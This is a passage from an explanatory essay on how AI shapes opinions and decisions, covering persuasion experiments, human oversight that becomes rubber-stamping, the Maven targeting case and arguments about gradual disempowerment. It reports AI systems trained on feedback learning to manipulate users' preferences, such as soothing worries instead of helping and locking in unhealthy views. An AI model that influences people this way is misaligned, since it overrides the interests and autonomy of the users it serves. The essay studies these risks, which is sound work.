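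This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly swing an election by changing a chatbot's instructions, but it is much less reassuring about private decisions. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, whereas a user who asks which flat to rent, or whether to forgive her brother, has already raised the subject on which the chatbot could influence her. In a side test closer to that situation, participants had to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present it favourably to some of them. Those participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks later.

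### Drafts, summaries and feeds

An AI can also influence someone's opinion while helping them express it. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed both what these people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

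Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on that project, and his team later ran a similar experiment on topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. As Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports, a participant might type "In my view", and the assistant would suggest finishing the sentence with an argument against executions. People who saw such suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of them. A warning that AI can make mistakes did not prevent this shift. About three quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

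*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for how a rejected suggestion can change a person's mind, based on a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. For example, a writer who might have thought of her cousin's time in prison instead considers a constitutional amendment that the assistant suggested. All these studies used deliberately biased assistants, so the results show what a biased assistant could do but not how biased ordinary ones are.

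Search engines now often put an AI summary above the list of results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock result pages about debated health topics to 2,004 people. Summaries that stressed benefits or harms shifted attitudes in the matching direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. Summaries that stressed harms also clearly affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either.

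Feed algorithms select the posts people see but don't write them. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to have the same policy priorities as Republicans and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably, but their party loyalties did not change.

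Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. The algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching it off, so its influence lasted. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect, but it only replaced the algorithm with a time-ordered feed, so it could have missed this kind of influence. However, the people who switched the algorithm on were unusual, because only about a quarter of participants had been using the time-ordered feed, which was not the default.

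### Do shared models make ideas more alike?

Suppose ten writers each ask the same model for a story about a lighthouse, and it suggests to most of them that the keeper finds some old letters. Each story may be better than its author would have managed alone, but most of the ten will share a plot point. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises experiments that found this pattern. Writers who got ideas from a language model produced stories that raters found more creative individually but more similar as a set. People who used ChatGPT to think of ideas also produced ones that were less distinct from one another's.

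*The convergence paradox* points out that sameness is a property of a collection, and that people inside a uniform market can still feel distinctive. A writer therefore couldn't detect the sameness by rereading only her own work. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that even small, closed groups develop variety from their members' own lives, and that a system shared by the whole world could prevent such variety from appearing.

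However, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* reports that artists who used AI contributed new ideas faster than others after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and modify. It also reports that the group of people contributing new ideas became more varied over time. The design of the tools may partly explain why findings differ. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a shared assistant can draw all authors towards one norm, while personalised assistants can let each author settle into her own style.

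Personalisation has its own danger, since an assistant that learns what a person likes may also keep her from outgrowing it.

### Serving preferences that the system can change

Developers usually train AI systems as if what people want were fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when it isn't. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. It's unclear which request the assistant should follow. The problem is worse if the assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction and has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice is then truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the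 start.

A second example puts numbers on the conflict. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which can count as 0. Bob rates the first showing at −100. It turns him into a believer, and he rates each later showing at +100. Three showings then have different totals depending on which Bob does the rating:

| Whose standards count | Total for three showings |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
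| Bob after he has changed | +300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time use roughly the last method, because each click reflects the person at the time he clicks. By this method, after two showings converting Bob does as well as not converting him, and from the third onwards it does better.

Judging everything by Bob's original standards would protect him here. But if he had already been a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would best satisfy those preferences by keeping him one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what its user approves of while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, then keeps encouraging them when he might have come to question them. Making a system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can create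 others. A system that optimized only for the first showing, for example, would leave Bob alone. The researchers compared eight definitions of serving someone well when their preferences can change. Each either permitted bad influence or was so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing.

We can't tell from the numbers alone which Bob is right. The same numbers would fit a boy who hates his piano lessons and will later be glad of them equally well. The two cases differ in how the change came about, which a table of ratings leaves out. A system could record some of that history, but somebody would still have to decide which histories are acceptable.

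Later experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues with simulated users showed that training an AI on user feedback can lead it to influence users in harmful ways. Kirk and colleagues found a gap between wanting to continue with an AI and enjoying it, which suggests that even one person at one moment may give two different ratings. Most of the persuasion experiments measured opinions about policies, and there is far less evidence on whether an assistant can change what people want from their own lives.

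### Do rival AI systems cancel each other out?

People can choose among several assistants, and campaigns on both sides can use AI, so opposite influences might cancel. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in experiments around the 2024 American election, chatbots advocating for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris drew the other candidate's voters towards their own. The shift was a couple of points, according to Scientific American. If both sides reached equally many people, the election result might hardly change.

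If chatbots drew a thousand voters to one side and a thousand to the other, the vote total would stay the same, but all two thousand people would still have been influenced. For the effects to cancel within one person, she would have to hear both sides, and each participant in these experiments talked to only one advocate. The two sides may also be unevenly matched. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots made less accurate factual claims when they supported right-wing positions.

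Competition among AI assistants does not reduce a slant they all share. Suppose ten assistants have equal numbers of users. Each has its own slant that moves its users' opinions 5 points in a random direction, and similar training gives all ten an additional slant that moves opinions 2 points in the same direction. The separate slants will typically shift the population's average opinion by only about 1.6 points in either direction, or about half a point if there are a hundred assistants. The shared slant will shift the average by 2 points regardless of the number of assistants.

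Researchers disagree about how similar real models are. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites evidence that models trained to suit human preferences show far less variety in their concepts than human populations do. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of how often 105 language models choose the same answers, cites both a paper that calls the models an "artificial hivemind" and a later re-evaluation of the evidence for this similarity. Rival companies can also have common interests, and may want the same laws even while they compete for users. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because AI developers have promoted research on it as a response to job losses.

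Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by watching for changes in how chatbots answer the same questions. This would catch one company changing its chatbot's instructions. To find a slant that every model has had from the start, auditors would have to compare the models' answers with those of a varied group of people.

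## When does human approval stop deciding anything?

An organisation can keep a person's signature on every decision long after she has stopped affecting the outcome. A heavy enough caseload can cause this, as can a screen that shows her only information the AI system already had, even if she is allowed to disagree with the system. It can also happen without anyone intending it. A bank that buys a scoring system to save labour saves very little if its staff redo every case by hand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes this trade-off as a long-standing concern in automation, where overseers risk either trusting the machine too much or doing all the work themselves.

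### Three hundred cases a day

Suppose a benefits office gives a reviewer 300 applications in an eight-hour day, each with an AI recommendation to approve or refuse. She has 96 seconds per case, but checking one properly takes ten minutes, because she has to open the documents, compare them with the form and perhaps phone someone. She can therefore check 48 cases, or 16%, and the AI's recommendation decides the other 252. If each click on "confirm" takes ten seconds, she has time to check only 43.

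In those 252 cases the output determines the decision, because the result would be the same whoever had her job. Even if the recommendation has no influence on her in the 48 cases she checks, her follow rate for the whole day is 0.84.

Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases, or 15 a day. If she picks her 48 at random, she will find two or three of these errors and sign the other twelve or thirteen. Her override rate, the share of recommendations she rejects, will be under 1%. A reviewer with unlimited time would have rejected 5%, but a manager might take the lower rate as proof that the system is excellent.

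She could instead concentrate on the refusals. If the system recommends refusal for 45 of the 300 cases, she can check all of those properly in seven and a half hours, which leaves about seven seconds for each approval. Nobody would then lose a benefit without a proper check by a person, though wrong approvals would still go through. Checking all 300 cases properly would take 50 hours of work a day, more than six reviewers could do.

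Extra time helps little without extra information. If her screen shows only a score and the form from which the system calculated it, she can repeat the calculation, but probably less consistently than the machine. *Man and machine* makes a similar distinction for courts, where an algorithm predicts from recorded facts such as age and charges, while a judge may also notice remorse or a gang tattoo (and may be swayed by tiredness or a defendant's manner). A reviewer who never meets the applicant or sees a new document has far less to add than such a judge.

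Fear of blame can lead a reviewer to approve a decision she thinks is wrong, even when she has the time and the facts to challenge it. If she overrules the system and is wrong, she alone is blamed. If she follows it and it is wrong, she shares the blame with the vendor, her manager and everyone else who uses it. Suppose the blame is ten times worse for her when she wrongly overrules the system than when she wrongly follows it. Overruling is then the safer choice for her only when she is more than about 91% sure that the system is wrong. If she is 60% sure, she approves the decision although she thinks it is probably a mistake. A target for cases closed per hour also encourages her to approve if agreeing takes ten seconds and disagreeing takes ten minutes.

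### Do overrides improve decisions?

In the randomised trial of the pretrial risk score, American judges overruled the score's recommendation about 30% of the time. According to *Man and machine*, judges who saw the score misjudged the risk of reoffending about as often as those who didn't.

Some overrides make matters worse. The same review describes Stevenson and Doleac's study of a sentencing tool in Virginia. Judges departed from the tool's advice partly according to the offender's age, job and marital status, generally towards leniency, but their departures also meant longer sentences for Black offenders. In the researchers' tentative simulation, always following the tool's advice to divert offenders from prison shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. The tool's influence on judges shrank over the years, whereas in Oberman's model reliance grows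 with use.

Other overrides help. Angelova and colleagues, whose study the review also covers, looked at 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. Those judges were much less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. With so few judges the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that human review works when the reviewer has information the system lacks and can tell which parts of it matter.

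The review finds no sign of over-reliance in the courts so far. Judges are probably among the people least likely to approve software recommendations without scrutiny, because they hear the parties and have clear authority to ignore a score. They have relied more on human advice. A 1975 study cited in the review found that judges setting bail said they weighed many factors, yet relied almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended.

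Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see an algorithm's score when they decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward. The workers' decisions narrowed the gap to 9%. Their approval changed which families were investigated, although a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that they chose the right ones.

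These results make it hard to defend a rule that merely requires a human in the process. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, also covered in *Man and machine*, people who saw a risk score predicted better than people without one but worse than the score alone. Adding a person to a fairly accurate system can therefore reduce its accuracy, and a person who always defers to the system can't correct its errors. The doctors in Pakistan accepted planted errors even after a 20-hour course on AI, so training doesn't reliably prevent such deference.

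*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight first as a problem of how an organisation arranges work, and second as one of screen design. Overseers need to know that they may overrule the system, and their training should include cases in which it is known to be wrong. Their careers must not suffer if overruling the system slows their work. When they make a decision, they also need to see how confident the system is and where its limits lie. The benefits reviewer might know that overruling is allowed but have none of the other support.

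The same work distinguishes three arrangements, in which people approve each decision, step in on exceptions, or set the goals and review overall results. The last is the loosest and scales best, but people notice harm to individuals late. In an office with 300 cases per reviewer, having reviewers step in on exceptions would at least be more honest than having them sign off on all 300, since everyone would know which decisions no person had examined.

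### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The American military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help select targets and plan strikes. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can rank targets, propose which unit should hit each one and with what weapon, and produce a new list once damage reports come in. Commanders pick a target and a plan of attack by clicking on a screen. Since late 2024 the system had included Anthropic's model Claude.

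*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, slightly less time than the benefits reviewer has for each form. The comparison is loose, because many people shared the work and had listed some of the targets long before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to confirm that targets were legitimate.

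One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, although American officials have told several news organisations that the United States was responsible.

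Press accounts largely agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images from about 2016 show it fenced off, with its own entrance. An analyst noted changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Just Security recounts that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly created the strike's coordinates from the old record without checking that it was current.

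The accounts differ on what AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a likely cause and new technology an unlikely one. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who thought the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. Reviewers would have checked the compound again a day or two before the strike, but their images were old and gave them little reason to doubt the target. Klare, however, describes a preliminary assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision.

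In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review blamed the strike on over-reliance on AI, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. On this account, Maven helped cut vetting from hours to minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence, but it did not.

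CNN's sources, as The New Arab reports, describe almost the reverse. They allege that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency". If CNN's sources are right, people disregarded correct warnings from software, whereas according to Bloomberg's, they relied on software for a check it wasn't making. Both accounts could be true of different programs or different officers. Neither includes a reviewer who had current information about the school and the time to use it.

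Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions for re-examining the intelligence behind a target and flagging errors that human reviewers had missed. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Reports also conflict on Claude's general role. The New York Times writes that Claude does not directly create targets, while The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

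The evidence therefore does not establish that Maven or Claude recommended the school as a target, or even that the strike resulted from an AI output. It is also not publicly known who approved the strike or how long they looked at it. A human may well have made the final decision, as Amodei says of such strikes in general, but their approval decided little if the file they reviewed still described a military compound. A recent photograph might have saved the school even if an extra hour with the same file would not have.

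A later test casts doubt on Albergotti's argument that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Claude Opus 5.5 classed a primary school in Iran as a military target in roughly 70% of simulated trials by the evaluation company Vals AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). A simulation with a newer model can't show what happened in February, but it counts against assuming that more AI would have prevented the strike. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) likewise finds no evidence that Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or improved accuracy.

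Human approval failed in war long before Maven. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner without using AI, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. This agrees with the experiments in which students learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers. Yet no rule requires the Pentagon to pause or hold an independent audit after grave civilian harm, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, as The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports. AI verification could help if it uses recent images, but it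 will repeat the same mistake faster if it relies on the same outdated database.

### Where the law draws the line

European law has had to settle when a person's signature counts as human involvement in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company could apparently avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision, or by buying a score from another firm and claiming the final decision as its own.

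The second route came before the Court of Justice of the European Union in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The court had to decide whether SCHUFA had merely prepared a decision that the lender then made. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as noting that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and that any other reading would leave a gap in people's protection. The duty to comply therefore falls on the agency as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

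Like the follow rate, this test concerns how much the score influences the decision, even when a person signs it. It is less precise, because the court put no number on "strongly". If the bank nearly always refuses people with low scores, that also shows only agreement, since it might have refused many of the same people without SCHUFA.

The ruling doesn't ban such scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene, but that reviewer may also have only 96 seconds. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception so that a company could use it even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal concerned when automated decisions are lawful, not the court's view that a score can be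 one.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers to make human oversight possible for high-risk systems, which include many that score borrowers, screen job applicants or assess claims for benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum time per case and no test of whether overseers catch errors. An office could give its reviewer a working override button and still leave her with 252 cases she can't examine.

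These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European army could run its own version of Maven without meeting these requirements.

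## Why might competition push people out of decisions?

The benefits office could check every application properly if it hired six more reviewers. An insurance company with the same caseload would find that harder, because a rival that employed one reviewer to click "confirm" could charge less and take its customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that pressures like this could push people out of decisions throughout society. They call the result gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them step by step. Unlike a takeover, it doesn't require any AI system to seek power.

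### Being needed as a form of protection

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from an organisation that gives careers advice, divides the argument into six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve human interests fairly well on the whole.
2. Votes and purchases help to keep them that way, and so does their reliance on human labour and thought.
3. Systems that rely more on AI and less on people will serve people less well.
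4. AI may win roles from people partly because it follows its instructions more ruthlessly, which could make matters worse.
5. When one system stops serving people, others may follow, since rich companies, for example, influence governments.
6. People could therefore lose their influence little by little, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

Economies and governments also produce wars and pollution, as 80,000 Hours concedes, but over the long run the human population has grown, and people have become richer and live longer.

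The argument depends most on the idea that being needed protects people, even where votes and purchases do not. Suppose a dictator has cancelled elections and owns every shop, so his subjects can't vote him out or buy elsewhere. He still needs them to grow food, staff his offices and serve in his army, so he can't let them starve or anger so many that they stop work. He could do both if machines did all three jobs. Democratic rights partly depend on the same need. A government that cancels an election risks a general strike, but a strike wouldn't threaten a government that didn't need people's work.

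### The economy, culture and the state

Firms adopt AI to cut costs, and the early adopters usually do well. If a financial firm's trading software beats human traders, for example, its competitors buy similar software. The people AI replaces lose their wages and the power to strike or resign. They also lose influence as customers, because firms make what people with money will buy.

How bad this is depends on whether the loss is relative or absolute. Suppose people begin with all of an economy's income. Their incomes then rise by half while the economy grows thirtyfold, and companies run by AI keep and reinvest the rest. People would be richer than before but would receive only 5% of the economy's income, which is relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if those companies outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford to eat.

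The argument about culture draws on cultural evolution, the process by which beliefs, songs and customs spread as people copy them. Until now only people could copy them, so a custom that ruined its followers, such as a ban on farming, tended to disappear with them. AI systems can produce and pass on culture without living by it, and media companies have reason to let them, because the material is cheap to make and holds attention. A belief could then spread even if it harmed everyone who held it.

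In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the argument, Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that this old constraint would weaken, but he expects people to keep shaping culture as its paying audience. He predicts that people who watch addictive videos all day will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that culture largely forms what the audience wants. He gave the example of anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money, that influence right-wing debate in the United States. His example shows that influence doesn't require wealth, but those accounts earn their income by posting what Americans choose to read, so the audience still affects what they post.

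Governments face pressure from foreign rivals and from their budgets. An army that waits for human analysts may lose to one that doesn't. Replacing officials with AI also removes a check, because officials can refuse an order, leak it or resign.

Tax revenue gives governments another reason to care about their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI profits to states funded by oil, which have less reason to look after people whose work they don't tax. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. These two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment than of poverty. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's source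 of income doesn't by itself determine how it treats people.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well but control a small share of income and investment | People can't afford food, land or energy |
| Culture | AI makes most of what people read and watch, and they still enjoy it | The beliefs and habits that spread harm the people who adopt them |
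| State | The government looks after citizens who have no real say | The government neglects its citizens or treats them as a threat |

### How one loss weakens other defences

Suppose voters want a law that keeps human loan officers in their jobs. The banks have saved money by replacing them and can spend some of it lobbying against the law. The banks' allies pay for the AI systems that produce much of what voters read about the proposal. The government relies on taxing AI profits, so it has little incentive to reduce those profits. Kulveit and colleagues give such pressures as the reason people might see the problem and still fail to stop it.

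*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture at the start of the process, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It also takes as established that recommendation algorithms have shifted election outcomes, but the evidence is weaker than that. In the experiment on X's feed, for instance, the algorithm changed some people's policy priorities but not their party loyalties.

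The same connections could protect people. A healthy democracy can tax AI companies, pay for independent broadcasters and break up a monopoly, and all three would make the next election healthier. Since these systems work fairly well now, the argument holds only if losses spread faster than people repair them, and nobody has measured either rate.

### Two firms that would both rather hold back

Competition can lead people to give up decisions that they would prefer to keep. Suppose two insurers each choose whether their staff or an AI system will set prices. The table shows yearly profits in millions, with firm A's first:

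| | B's people decide | B delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| A's people decide | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| A delegates to AI | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps its people, A earns 12 million by delegating and 10 million by keeping its own. If B delegates, A earns 8 million by delegating and 6 million by keeping its people. A gains 2 million by delegating either way, and B faces the same choice. So both delegate, and each earns 8 million instead of the 10 million it would have earned if both had kept their people. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if the managers don't trust the AI or think that it's good for the industry.

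A fine of 3 million for delegating would solve the problem, and neither firm would have to pay it. The firms might also manage without a law if they compete year after year and can see what the other is doing. A firm that delegates first gains 2 million in the first year, then loses 2 million in every later year, once its rival has delegated too. Holding back therefore pays if next year's profit counts for at least half as much as this year's. With two hundred firms, at least one would probably delegate anyway.

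Real markets fit this pattern only if delegating takes business from rivals and every firm ends up worse off when they all delegate. High-speed share trading probably comes closest. The trader whose software reacts first wins the trade, but once all traders have equally fast software, they are all paying for software that gives none of them an advantage. The same could happen with job applications. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) asks whether AI agents that search on people's behalf might cause enough congestion to wipe out the savings. An applicant whose agent sends 500 applications improves her chances, but if everyone's agent does so, employers can't read them all.

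Many other markets don't fit this pattern. If AI catches fraud that staff miss, two insurers that both delegate might each earn 13, so there is no dilemma, although people still stop making the decisions. A firm without rivals isn't under this pressure, and some customers pay extra for a human decision. AI might also help firms to stop competing. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) simulated markets in which language models chose how much firms should produce and invest. The larger firms tended to push the market towards collusion, which raises firms' joint profits but harms their customers.

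The closest formal model, in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), is of firms that save money by replacing workers with AI but lose sales because those workers have less to spend. In one example, replacing a worker who costs 100 saves a firm 70, before the cost of fitting AI into the job, and the lost spending costs the industry 35. Seven firms share that loss, so the firm that replaces the worker bears only 5 of it. Each firm ends up automating 65% of its tasks, although the firms would make the most money together at 35%.

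The excess automation disappears if there is only one firm, or if displaced workers find work that pays as well. If they find better-paid work, firms automate too little. The simplest version of the model is a real prisoner's dilemma, but the harm comes from mass layoffs that reduce spending. A bank that replaces ten loan officers barely affects anyone's spending, so the model doesn't explain why firms would lose money by delegating decisions.

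### Replacing people or advising them

Accounts of gradual disempowerment often combine two different outcomes. AI might replace the people who make decisions, or people might keep making decisions but always follow AI's advice.

Kulveit and colleagues mainly support the prediction that AI will replace people. They write about machines that compete for human roles, including decision-making, and about what follows when people no longer fill those roles. They also suggest, in a passage that Davidson quotes, that politicians "might ostensibly make the decisions" while AI advises them on which laws to pass and how to write them. But this doesn't show that the politicians would be unable to reject the advice or would stop wanting to.

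Competition may favour keeping people who sometimes overrule AI. If a manager overrules the AI in one case out of ten and profits rise as a result, firms that let her do so will do better than firms that don't. Her role in these decisions is at risk if her changes cost money, or if they serve something that profits don't measure, such as patience with a customer who has just lost his job.

Competition can also force people to follow advice they doubt. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that goes against its AI's strategy and sees the share price collapse, because the AI's strategy was far better. Suppose investors learn to expect this and sell their shares whenever a board departs from its AI's advice. The directors would then follow the advice whatever they thought of it, and they would have followed the opposite advice too. Their follow rate would be close to 1 even though nobody had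 flattered them and they had lost none of their skills. This is probably the most direct way competition could lead AI outputs to determine decisions, but the case is hypothetical.

Sharma and colleagues expect a stage between human work and full automation, when teams of people and AI assistants compete with people who work alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could move away from those values even while people still hold the jobs. The researchers' study of Claude conversations didn't test whether such teams win.

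### Could people tell AI to protect them?

Davidson objects that people could use AI to defend their interests if it is aligned, which here means that it does what the people in charge of it want. People might lose their wages, but they would still own the companies and machines, and AI could invest the income for them. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could ask a truthful AI where events were heading and agree to change course. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

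Kulveit answered in the same comments that property and taxes both depend on state enforcement, so people who live on dividends would depend on the state even more than workers do. Someone who loses her savings can get by if she can still work, but a pensioner may not. He also expects an institution's AI to serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge. For example, British officials collect taxes in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in what they collect or how the government spends it.

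Another commenter pointed out that British kings were forced from power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This weakens Kulveit's analogy, because it suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing control and fight back. That is less reassuring for people who had little power to begin with.

Davidson also tried to construct a scenario in which everyone loses despite aligned AI. In it, customers prefer assistants that flatter them, companies stop selling the ones that give unwelcome warnings, and eventually even the companies' leaders have no truthful adviser. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but thought staff would have strong reasons to keep a truthful model for themselves. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* likewise describes ways people could be disempowered even if they had superhuman advisers that didn't scheme against them and a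 reliable way to switch AI off.

Davidson's objection is a good argument against the claim that all people would lose their influence. But it gives little reason to think that people who own no shares would keep theirs, and most people could be disempowered in the world he expects.

### Can law keep people in their roles?

A law that binds every competitor removes the reason to delegate before rivals do, as the fine did for the two insurers. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios overlook how hard people might fight for such laws, and that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. American screenwriters have gone on strike to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička also expects the European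 Union, China and the United States to diverge, which makes a uniform worldwide loss unlikely.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that decision-makers who resist the pressure will eventually lose their positions to those who don't. According to Jedlička, they also expect AI-enhanced security forces to put down any revolt, and compare people in the worst case to "cattle in an industrial farm". *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that democracies can hold economic power to account at all, because universal suffrage hasn't undone the inequality that private wealth produces. That doubt goes too far, because parliaments have capped working hours and banned child labour over employers' objections.

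Laws that require people to make certain decisions work best when they apply to all competitors. A country can require human judges and teachers without losing business to anyone abroad. Such a requirement is much harder to maintain in an export industry or an army, because foreign rivals may have no such rule. Even if the law is obeyed, people may do no more than sign off on an AI's decisions.

### Why didn't earlier automation do this?

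Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, and most people are still needed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes optimists who expect the same with AI. They think it will take over parts of jobs and make workers more productive, and that new jobs and industries will employ the people it displaces.

The reply is that earlier machines did narrow jobs. A power loom could weave cloth but couldn't keep the mill's accounts or design the next loom, so people moved to work that machines couldn't do. If AI learns new kinds of work as quickly as people do, they will have no such work to move to. The historical record is also mixed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Autor and colleagues, who found that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace.

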